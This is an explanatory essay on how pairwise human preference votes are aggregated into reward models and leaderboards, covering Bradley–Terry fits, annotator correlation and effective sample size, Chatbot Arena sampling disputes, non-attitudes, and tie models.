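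Procaccia and colleagues require that adding a near-copy of a response barely change any of the rewards, and prove that the standard fit fails this test. They instead give less weight to responses in crowded regions. If responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, each response's weight is the share of the line that is closer to it than to any other response. Two responses at 0.2 and 0.8 each have a weight of 0.5. Adding a near-copy at 0.82 changes the weights to 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19, so the two similar responses together still have a weight of 0.5. Their fit multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses.

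They prove that the weighted fit passes the test, provided that judges' opinions change smoothly from one response to a similar one. They also tried it on AI-written answers to one prompt, with AI models as the annotators, and found that adding near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. The experiment was small, and the method depends on the developer's measure of similarity, which may rate two answers as similar even when they differ by a "not" that makes them very different to a reader.

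### Two answers from the same judge

The shares of wins for each pair can be identical in two very different populations.

| Population | Half of the judges | The other half | Position of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A, B, C | C, B, A | Everyone's second choice |
| Two | B, C, A | A, C, B | First for half, last for half |

Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so no method can tell the populations apart if each judge compares only one pair. But if each judge compares A with B and then B with C, the results differ. In population one, B wins exactly one of the two comparisons for every judge, while in population two, B wins both for half of the judges and neither for the rest.

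Halpern and colleagues describe recent work showing that, under certain assumptions about how judges form their preferences, two comparisons from each judge are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences. This requires the developer to record which comparisons came from the same judge, information that standard reward training discards.

Knowing how preferences vary among users gives a developer more choices. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. A developer who prefers broad approval could multiply the values instead of averaging them, which gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. Some researchers train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Others fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed split, without first sorting annotators into groups.

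Researchers can still use a reward model to detect that opinions vary when nobody has recorded who gave which answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's public preference data, in which judges chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They checked which answers the reward models scored higher on prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers. A model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time.

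They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each response, as Zhang and colleagues' models do. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of this range, instead of the average, cut the rate to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points below the ordinary model's. The range doesn't show who objects to a response or why.

### Vegans and bicycles

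Keeping each judge's identity doesn't help much if most of the votes are missing, as in New York, where the model had to fill in about 90% of the opinion matrix. Salganik and Levy give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a survey includes the idea "more bike racks in Manhattan", all vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often.

Suppose a city has 100 vegans, who each value an idea at 1, and 100 other people, who each value it at −1. The true average is 0. Vegans vote more, so 80 of them see the idea, compared with 20 of the others. The average among these 100 voters is 0.6. The model fills in the missing values from a bell curve centered on roughly 0.6, so an idea that divides the city evenly looks popular.

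The model would make this mistake even for someone who had voted against every other cycling idea, because it ignores how a person voted on similar ideas. Salganik and Levy suggest adding information about the respondents, such as whether they are vegan, and about the topic of each idea. This works only if the organizers know which differences matter and collect that information from visitors.

A reward model has to infer much more, since it stands in for every user's opinion of every possible response. If a few busy annotators label most of the data, their tastes count the most. A developer who hasn't kept a record of who labeled what can't check whether those tastes differ from everyone else's.

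### Is the Borda count a reasonable compromise?

B has a good claim to first place in the original example because every judge ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over those that only a narrow majority supports. This seems sensible for a chatbot that gives the same answer to many kinds of people. The Borda count also takes the size of each majority into account, whereas the Copeland rule treats 55% and 100% alike. Critics object that the Borda count favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

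An average win rate can detect less than either the defense or the criticism implies. In the two populations above, B's average is 0.5 whether every judge ranks it second or half love it and half hate it. The Borda count can rank a compromise above the favorite of a narrow majority, but it can't distinguish a compromise from a response that divides people evenly. A developer who wants to avoid divisive responses needs to know how individual judges voted.

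If the goal is the highest average value, every rule has bad worst cases. Halpern and colleagues report results by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang for judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model and whose values lie between 0 and 1. In these results, η is the log-odds that a judge chooses the better response when the gap in value is 1, so more decisive judges have a higher η. When each judge makes one comparison and η is large, any rule can end up with a response worth only about 2/η as much as the best one. The Borda count can do half as well as that or worse. Nash learning, which trains a model that no rival can beat on average, does no worse than about 2/η. The gap between the rules may be much smaller for typical groups of judges.

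The compromise is hardest to defend when the people with the most at stake are a small share of the voters. Among the chatbot's customers, 80% preferred not to read about the Pell Grant. Given only those votes, any rule that counted everyone equally and picked the option most people preferred out of two would have given the same result as the Borda count.

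## The assumption that judgments are independent

A Bradley–Terry fit multiplies the probabilities of all the votes, and the reward model's loss does the equivalent by adding their logarithms. Multiplying is correct only if the votes are independent, an assumption Salganik and Levy state when they set up the model for their wiki surveys. Suppose the scores give response A a 60% chance of beating B. The fit then gives two votes for A a joint probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. But if one annotator cast both votes and always answers that question the same way, the probability is 60%, because the first vote determines the second.

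Without the assumption, each vote contributes two factors:

P(pair shown | earlier votes) × P(answer | pair, earlier votes)

The usual likelihood includes only P(answer | pair) for each vote. We can leave earlier votes out of this probability if we assume that a judge's past answers don't help predict the error in the next one, and that judges don't influence one another. We can also leave out the probability that each pair was chosen if we assume that the choice of pairs provides no information about the scores beyond what the recorded votes already provide.

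### Many labels from few judges

Suppose 40 annotators label 1,000 pairs each, and a developer wants to know how much people favor the longer of two answers. Annotators who like long answers will pick them again and again, so their thousandth label adds much less than their first. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Leslie Kish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to test prompts written from shared templates, and it works the same way for judges:

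effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of labels, m is the number from each judge, and ρ is the correlation between two labels by the same judge. If ρ is 0.05, the 40,000 labels give about as much information as 785 independent ones. I assumed the value of 0.05, but annotators don't have to differ much to produce it. If they pick the longer answer half the time on average, a ρ of 0.05 means their individual rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so one annotator might pick it 39% of the time and another 61%.

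| Judges | Labels from each | Total labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 672 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 785 |
| 40 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 798 |
| 40 | 6,000 from five judges, about 286 from the rest | 40,000 | 174 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 27,586 |

With 40 judges, the effective sample size can never exceed 40/0.05, or 800, however many labels the developer buys. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimates that a standard test needs about 730 independent judgments to detect a 56–44 preference between two AI models reliably. The same formula gives about 1,050 for a 55–45 preference. If ρ is 0.05 for that question too, 40 judges could just about detect the 56–44 preference reliably, but never the 55–45 one. Lee's figures are for the best case, since the positive correlation that repeat judges produce can only make detection harder.

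The fourth row applies when a few judges supply most of the labels. The formula uses the average number of labels per judge, so it understates the loss of effective sample size when some judges label much more than others. If five judges supply three quarters of the labels and every label counts equally, the effective size falls from 785 to 174.

A dataset's effective size depends on the question, because ρ does. If all 40 annotators reject made-up facts equally often, ρ is zero for that question and every label counts in full. If they differ over bullet points or jokes, the reward model learns the average taste of 40 people but is fitted as if the 40,000 labels were independent. Testing the model on held-out labels won't reveal this if the same 40 people wrote them.

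*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require assuming a value for ρ. For every two results from the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the average, then adds these products to the ordinary variance. If results within a group are unrelated, the products cancel and the margin of error stays the same. If they are identical, each group counts as a single observation. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, below which the corrected margins tend to be too narrow, so even the corrected margin for 40 annotators may be somewhat too small.

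A judge's choice can also depend on what came just before it. Since March 2026, Arena (the current name of Chatbot Arena) has turned some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in these votes the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each pattern to its Bradley–Terry formula to keep them from affecting the scores. It could do this because it records each answer's position and the earlier part of the chat, but it can't add a term for a taste it doesn't know about.

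### Heavy voters

Under All Our Ideas' quick formula, someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. Salganik and Levy correct this in their full analysis by giving each respondent one row of the opinion matrix and averaging over the rows. In the New York survey, 100 votes from one person make that person's row more accurate, but it is still only one of 1,397 rows.

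In a simplified version of the model, each vote is a noisy reading of how much a person values one idea, and the noise is as large as the differences between people. When the model estimates the idea's average value, it gives a person who has voted on it k times a weight proportional to 1/(1 + 1/k). That is 0.5 for one vote and 0.99 for 100 votes, so someone who votes 100 times has about twice, rather than 100 times, the influence of someone who votes once.

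The correction is much weaker when people spread their votes over a long list. With New York's 269 ideas, a person who voted 100 times would have seen about half of the list, and a person who voted once would have seen two ideas. The model fills in the missing values from the people who did vote on each idea. Heavy voters are overrepresented in that group for almost every idea, so they keep much of their extra influence. The quick scores and the full ones were very similar, which could mean that heavy voters in New York and at the OECD wanted much the same things as everyone else, or that the full model didn't reduce heavy voters' influence by much.

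Reward models usually have no such correction, so an annotator with 6,000 labels has 6,000 times the weight of someone with one. A few votes can matter a lot when the leading items are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a handful of votes can change which AI models rank highest on a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena's.

### Which pairs the judges see

Comparing some pairs more often than others doesn't by itself bias a Bradley–Terry fit. Zermelo designed the method for tournaments with uneven schedules like this. Choosing the next pair based on earlier results is also harmless if the model is correct, because the choice depends only on votes the fit already includes.

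Choosing the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict can save many comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested a method that does this in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They measure the value of a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins, so an even pair is worth 0.25 and a 90–10 pair only 0.09. In a simulation with 100 items, their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to do better. But the simulated judges all worked from the same true value for each item, so the simulation tested this way of choosing pairs only under conditions where it is safe.

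When no single scale fits the judgments, the ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that this can happen even with unlimited votes and no change in anyone's preferences. It can happen with the judges from the previous section, of whom 55% rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A.

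| How often judges see each pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0.99 | 1.52 | 0 |
| A against B ten times as often as the other pairs | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0 |

A site that matched the two leaders most often, to settle which was better, would therefore rank A first, while a site that chose pairs evenly would rank B first. Sargent and colleagues weight each vote by 1 divided by the probability of showing that pair. An A–B vote then counts a tenth as much, and the scores return to those in the first row. The few votes on a rarely shown pair get large weights, which makes the scores noisier, so their method requires every pair to have some minimum chance of appearing. Weighting makes the ranking independent of the schedule, but whether B should come first still depends on the choice of voting rule.

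*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how often Chatbot Arena shows each model, using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Between January and March 2025, the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while Reka, a smaller company, never exceeded 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it also reweights the votes so that the scores stay unbiased however often each model is shown.

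Reweighting deals with unequal sampling rates, but it can't replace missing votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts was also changing. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model's score therefore comes from an older mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues also simulated four models competing on two kinds of task, with the balance between the tasks shifting halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the order of the others. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how much it has affected the real leaderboard.

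The paper's most serious complaint is that companies could test several versions of a model anonymously and publish the result for only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

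Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes its higher score benefits from that noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, picking the better of two scores for the same model raises the published score by about 6 points on average.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. These gains include real differences in quality between versions, and a company that finds and releases a better model has earned its higher score. Arena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink toward zero as new votes arrive. Arena's estimate seems closer to the size of the bias alone, though both sides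 have a stake in the answer. Arena runs the leaderboard, and several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until enough votes have come in after the release. Collecting as many new votes as old ones cuts the bias roughly in half.

Deliberate manipulation is another risk. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that dishonest votes can move a model up or down the ranking.

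### Guidelines that make judges agree

All Our Ideas keeps its ranking off the voting page so that respondents are less likely to copy earlier voters. If a few early voters like an idea and later ones choose it because it is ahead, the later votes mostly repeat the early ones. Respondents can still look at the ranking between votes, so the design reduces this influence but doesn't remove it.

AI developers make their annotators' judgments less independent by giving everyone the same written guidelines, as AlpacaFarm did, so that different people will judge alike. If the guidelines push annotators toward cautious answers, hiring more of them doesn't average out that bias, because they all share it.

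If we want to know what people would prefer without these guidelines, the whole team is one cluster, because a different developer's guidelines might have produced different labels. If ρ is again 0.05, the design effect reduces the 40,000 labels to the equivalent of about 20 independent ones. Clustered standard errors can't detect this dependence, because they rely on comparing clusters and there is only one.

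Developers arguably want this agreement. If a developer asks which answer contains fewer made-up facts, an annotator who ignores that standard is making a mistake, and training annotators reduces such mistakes. On this view, independence from the guidelines would be a defect. New York's survey was different because the Mayor's Office wanted to know what residents thought. If it had told them to prefer cheap ideas, the ranking would have shown mainly how well they followed instructions.

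The reply is right about standards, but judges who agree may all be misreading a standard in the same way. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models from seven model families as judges on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most were wrong on about a third of the 1,000 items in the main test, and they tended to be wrong on the same ones. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges, which under Kish's formula implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between their errors. A developer who replaces annotators with several AI models may therefore gain much less than the number of models suggests. The test could detect these shared errors because it had reference answers. A developer can likewise check some labels about made-up facts against the truth, but has no reference answers for which of two jokes is funnier.

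RLHF labels mix two purposes, applying a standard and polling annotators' preferences. AlpacaFarm's guidance warned annotators about made-up information and also appealed to their own preferences, and both went into a single choice for each pair. A developer applying a standard should want annotators to agree and should check them against known answers, whereas polling preferences requires many people who have had as little instruction as possible. Someone who has only the final labels can't tell which choices came from the guidelines and which from the annotators' own tastes, and the reward model learns both as one score.

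## The assumption that a preference exists before the question

Thurstone expected judges to contradict themselves, and his scale depends on that variation for its unit of measurement. But he also assumed that each sample makes one impression on a judge more often than any other, and that the judge's impressions vary around it. A person who has no opinion, and picks an answer because someone has asked, has no such most frequent impression. That person's answers still count toward the share of judgments favoring each sample, and Thurstone's law of comparative judgment converts those shares into distances as usual.

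### Answering without an opinion

In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse argued that much of the public answers survey questions without already having an opinion. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin tossing.

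In *Nonattitudes*, Smith (1981) reviews Converse's explanation and the argument that followed. Converse divided the public into people with fixed opinions and people with none, who guessed out of politeness or to hide their ignorance. These guesses became known as non-attitudes. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and it implied that up to 80% of people had no real position on that question.

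Converse's test relied on people who changed sides between 1956 and 1958. If they were all guessing, their 1960 answers should have had no relation to their 1958 answers, and on the power and housing question this was nearly true. Critics, including Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, blamed the questions instead. They thought most people had stable attitudes but gave answers that varied around those attitudes, which is close to Thurstone's theory.

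For questions with two answers, the test can't separate these explanations. Here are two imaginary populations, each divided evenly between the two sides:

| Population | Same answer twice | Same answer three times | Changers who repeat their second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% never change, 70% toss a coin | 65% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Everyone gives a favored answer 77% of the time | 65% | 47.5% | 50% |

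A waverer who has given each answer once is equally likely to have given them in either order, so knowing the latest answer doesn't help predict the next one. A fourth interview would begin to distinguish the two populations, because 39% of the first and 36% of the second would give the same answer all four times. AI preference data rarely include even two answers from the same annotator to the same question.

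Other evidence shows more directly that some people answer without an opinion. Smith describes a survey in the Cincinnati area in which 33% of people took sides on a law that did not exist. When a 1978 national survey asked people how liberal or conservative they were, 4.7% said they didn't know, compared with 22.4% when the question offered "don't know" as an option.

These answers aren't always random. Many people who gave an opinion on the obscure Monetary Control Act assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, though it dealt with bank regulation. Smith concludes that attitudes probably lie on a continuum from nonexistent, through loose and changeable, to settled.

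For reward models, it matters whether annotators without a preference guess at random or from a cue. Suppose 60% of annotators have a real preference between two answers, and 55% of them prefer the shorter one. If the other 40% choose at random, the shorter answer still wins, but with a smaller lead, at 53% of the judgments. If the other 40% always pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the shorter one wins only 33%.

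### Preferences formed on the spot

A preference can also be real but not form until someone asks for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to RLHF, drawing on the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on "the construction of preference". In Slovic's view, people form a judgment from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, and don't hold a complete ranking of everything.

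The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. People choose A over B, then give B the higher number when they rate each one. Bansal and colleagues' finding that ratings and choices often disagree for AI responses looks related. People also choose differently depending on whether they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate.

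The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from the ones on their mind. These considerations resemble Thurstone's varying impressions. But Thurstone treated the distribution of impressions as a fixed property of an item, whereas a new wording or format can change the distribution, including its center.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a preference formed on the spot can be worth training on. If an annotator would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference whose strength can be measured. Ghafouri and colleagues are concerned about annotators who have no preference, and about choices that vary with features a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a dataset that shows each pair once, in one format.

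### The same annotator, twice

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often annotators contradict themselves in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Both use scales that run up to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts rated by the same annotator and counted the two scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%).

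Both figures include differences that aren't contradictions. In 70 of the 136 PRISM conflicts, the prompts were identical but the answers were not, and people may reasonably score different answers differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 conflicts, the annotator gave that prompt the higher rating, as the researchers expected.

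Exact repeats are a better test. In 44 cases, a PRISM annotator rated the same answer, from the same AI model to the same prompt, more than once and gave it scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
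| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. The types also depend partly on how the researchers defined them. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, so all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that group. But PRISM shows several answers on one screen, and a reply to "Hello" may look better or worse depending on the answers next to it. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, the area that worries the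 researchers most.

PluriHarms also provides a test of wording, since the researchers judged three of its seven pairs to be the same request in different words. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

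For two of these three pairs, the average scores of the two versions differed by about a point or less. The individual swings canceled out, as Thurstone's theory would predict. For the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65, and a larger group of annotators would not have removed that difference. Wording may not be the only cause, since only the first version mentions ignoring alarms.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

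Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers therefore argue that inconsistency biases the results toward permissiveness. They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

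Filtering probably has a smaller effect than one would expect from these numbers. Removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by about half of the 13.2 points. The 18.6% may also combine two tests. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only consistent annotators took part, and for 11 when only inconsistent ones did. Together that is 28 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or just under 19%, while the 17 alone would be about 11%.

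The filter may also remove the wrong people. An annotator who gives 100 to everything about child safety looks consistent, while one who rates mild questions differently from dangerous ones looks inconsistent. The researchers' list includes pairs on one topic that they thought deserved different ratings, so some of the supposed inconsistency may be careful judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

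### From ratings to comparisons

These experiments used ratings, and an unstable rating doesn't necessarily mean an unstable choice. Suppose one answer is 10 points better than another, and a person's score for each varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 20. As in the earlier example of two chatbot answers, the person picks the better one 64% of the time if the two scores vary independently, and 76% if they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75. The chance of making the same choice on two occasions is 54% with independent scores and 64% with correlated ones.

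The reactor result is even harder to apply to RLHF. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt's wording can't directly favor one of them. But a side-by-side comparison can itself create preferences by drawing attention to the most visible differences between the responses.

The most direct evidence on comparisons comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated their choice 68% of the time. They could be wavering equally on every pair, or they could have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Answers to comparisons are therefore also unstable, but nobody has measured how much of that instability comes from people having no preference.

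Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that inconsistency averages out over many annotators, or that a richer noise model could account for it. They reply that some of the inconsistency skews answers in one direction, and that a single noise model would not separate problems that need different remedies. For example, a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite the instructions if annotators misunderstood the task. This is a good reason to find out why answers vary, although their evidence for a consistent direction depends on the disputed filter.

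Another objection is that the annotators were careless. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on content and wording. But carelessness might also depend on content, since people have little reason to concentrate on a greeting. The researchers also reject the objection that human feedback is becoming less important, saying it remains central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. They agree that it is an open question how common the problem is and how it affects trained models.

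Repeating only about 5% of the items would answer the objection about cost. For 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. That would give a good estimate of self-agreement for the whole dataset but a rough one for each person, since with 20 repeats chance alone moves an agreement rate of 68% by about 10 points.

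Repeating a comparison also can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else.

### When judges can't choose

Judges can report that they have no preference only if the format allows it. Thurstone's law applies when judges must choose one item or the other, however small the difference. In a later paper, *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone excluded the middle answer and told anyone who insisted on it that the paper was "of no interest to him". If two handwriting samples seemed equal, he assumed that half of the judges would put one first and half would put the other first.

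All Our Ideas excluded "I can't decide" answers from its scores, including more than 3,200 in New York. Suppose 100 people see a pair, 30 choose A, 10 choose B, and 60 can't decide. A wins 75% of the votes if we ignore the undecided answers, but 60% if we split them evenly, as Thurstone did.

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties decades ago. In 1967 P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed that a judge declares a winner only when the difference between the two impressions exceeds a threshold, whereas Thurstone had let any difference decide. With worths πi and πj, the model is:

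P(i wins) = πi / (πi + νπj)

Here ν sets the size of the threshold. At ν = 1 there are no ties, and the formula is Bradley–Terry. The chance that j wins has the same form with i and j swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie.

In 1970 Roger Davidson proposed another version:

P(i wins) = πi / (πi + πj + ν√(πiπj))

The chance of a tie is the third term in the denominator divided by the whole denominator. Davidson's ν starts at 0, where there are no ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson wanted to preserve the ratio of wins to losses that Luce's choice axiom requires, which the earlier model doesn't preserve. The table compares the two models for worths of 3 and 1, with ν chosen to give both the same share of ties.

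| Model | i wins | Tie | j wins | Wins per loss for i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75.0% | None | 25.0% | 3.0 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 2 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 4.2 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.8 | 55.7% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 3.0 |

Both models make ties most likely when the two worths are equal, so a tie is evidence that the worths are close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that reward models also benefit from this information, but notes that human-labeled preference datasets with ties are lacking because they are expensive to collect. Chatbot Arena is a partial exception, because its voters can declare a tie and often do.

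But a tie can also mean that a person is ambivalent or has no opinion. Smith found that about a third to a half of the people who gave no opinion in American election surveys were ambivalent, while most of the rest had no opinion. A model with ties would treat someone torn between two very different answers the same as someone who sees no difference between them.

### Learning from indecision

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, build a model that separates these two states. They assume that a person has several priorities that may favor different options. For each priority j, let wj be its weight and dj the amount by which it favors the first option. The model then calculates two quantities:

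- Strength: the sum of wj|dj|, which measures how much is at stake in total.
- Balance: the sum of wjdj, which measures how far the priorities favor one side overall.

A person is indifferent when the strength is below a threshold, and conflicted when the strength is above it but the balance is small in comparison.

Someone deciding which of two patients gets a kidney might give equal weight to years of life gained and to having dependents. If one patient is ahead by 0.6 on the first and behind by 0.6 on the second, the strength is 0.6 and the balance is zero. If the differences are only 0.05, the strength falls to 0.05 and the balance stays at zero. The Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split in both cases, although the first decision is agonizing and the second hardly matters.

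People seem to experience indecision. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or reversing an argument, in 18 of the 20. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

They then simulated people choosing among patients described by five features, and had a program learn the weight each person gave to every feature. In one test, the simulated people had to choose even when undecided, so they tossed a coin, followed their top priority, or favored the patient most like themselves. The program's estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, its choices of patient fell short of the best ones by at most 2.6% of what was typically at stake. In the worst case, the shortfall ranged from 17% to 39%, and it was largest when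 the simulated people favored patients like themselves.

In another test, the simulated people could report that they couldn't decide. The table shows the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions at a moderate level of indecision. The largest possible error is 2.

| How the program handled indecision | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| People could report it, and the program used the reports | 0.014 |
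| People had to choose, with exactly the noise that Bradley–Terry assumes | 0.16 |
| The program discarded undecided answers | 0.34 |

With reports of indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, few enough to ask a real person. These reports help because someone who can't choose between ten more years of life and a dependent child must give the two about equal weight, whereas a forced choice shows only which one they picked. Asking people whether they were conflicted or indifferent added almost nothing to a plain "can't decide".

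All Our Ideas discards undecided answers, the approach that did worst in the simulation. This doesn't show that New York's ranking was badly off, because the simulation learned one person's weights on known features and chose each question to be as informative as possible. Flanigan and Si expect the benefit to be smaller when questions are chosen at random. Forced choices also did better than reports of indecision when indecision was extreme, although that comparison assumes people resolve their indecision exactly as modeled.

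The simulated people also reported their indecision honestly. Real people might use the button to avoid the effort of choosing, and an annotator paid for each comparison would have a reason to do so. Repeating some pairs could help detect this, because someone torn between two answers should often be undecided about the same pair again, while someone saving effort has no reason to skip that pair in particular.

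## Using a fitted scale to set AI behavior

A scale that describes judges' opinions correctly can still be a poor target for training. New York's officials could ignore a high-scoring idea that made no sense, but in RLHF the training algorithm acts on every score, usually without a person reviewing it first.

### No zero point

Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the model can predict the same choice between two excellent responses as between two terrible ones. Suppose a user asks when a minor treaty was signed, and the language model writes two answers that both give the wrong year. The annotator picks the one that explains the background more clearly. Training then makes clear answers with the wrong year more common, because the annotator had no way to reject both.

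Chatbot Arena lets voters reject both answers, and between May 2023 and August 2024 they did so in 17.0% of votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these votes to test whether people's standards change. They kept only the 1,260,967 votes between models that stayed the same, such as dated versions that a company promises not to alter. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs of models had 50 or more votes in each calendar year, and voters rejected both answers more often in 2024 than in 2023 for all fourteen. Taken together, these pairs went from 15.5% of votes to 23.3%.

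During 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend up or down. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. The stronger model's share of wins fell in mid-2023, but there were few votes then.

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold that an answer's value must exceed for a voter to accept it. Suppose a voter values one answer at 3 and another at 2. If the threshold is 1, the voter picks the first answer. If it rises to 4, the voter rejects both but still values the first 1 point higher, and a paired comparison measures only that difference.

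Harder prompts or a different crowd don't seem to explain the whole rise. It was almost as large (1.63 points a month) after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, and it was 1.30 points on easy English prompts. Votes from the same network address also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers who arrived later cast harsher first votes. The size of the effect is uncertain because the public data leave out the text of the prompts and several people can share one address. The direction is clear, since all 28 versions of the main analysis gave a rise, from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

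This supports paired comparisons as a measuring tool, because choices stayed steady while standards moved. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model is good enough. An average model on the Arena in August 2024 would be expected to win 78% of the time against an average one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes at the end, compared with 19.4% at the start. The fitted scores show the improvement but not the nearly constant dissatisfaction.

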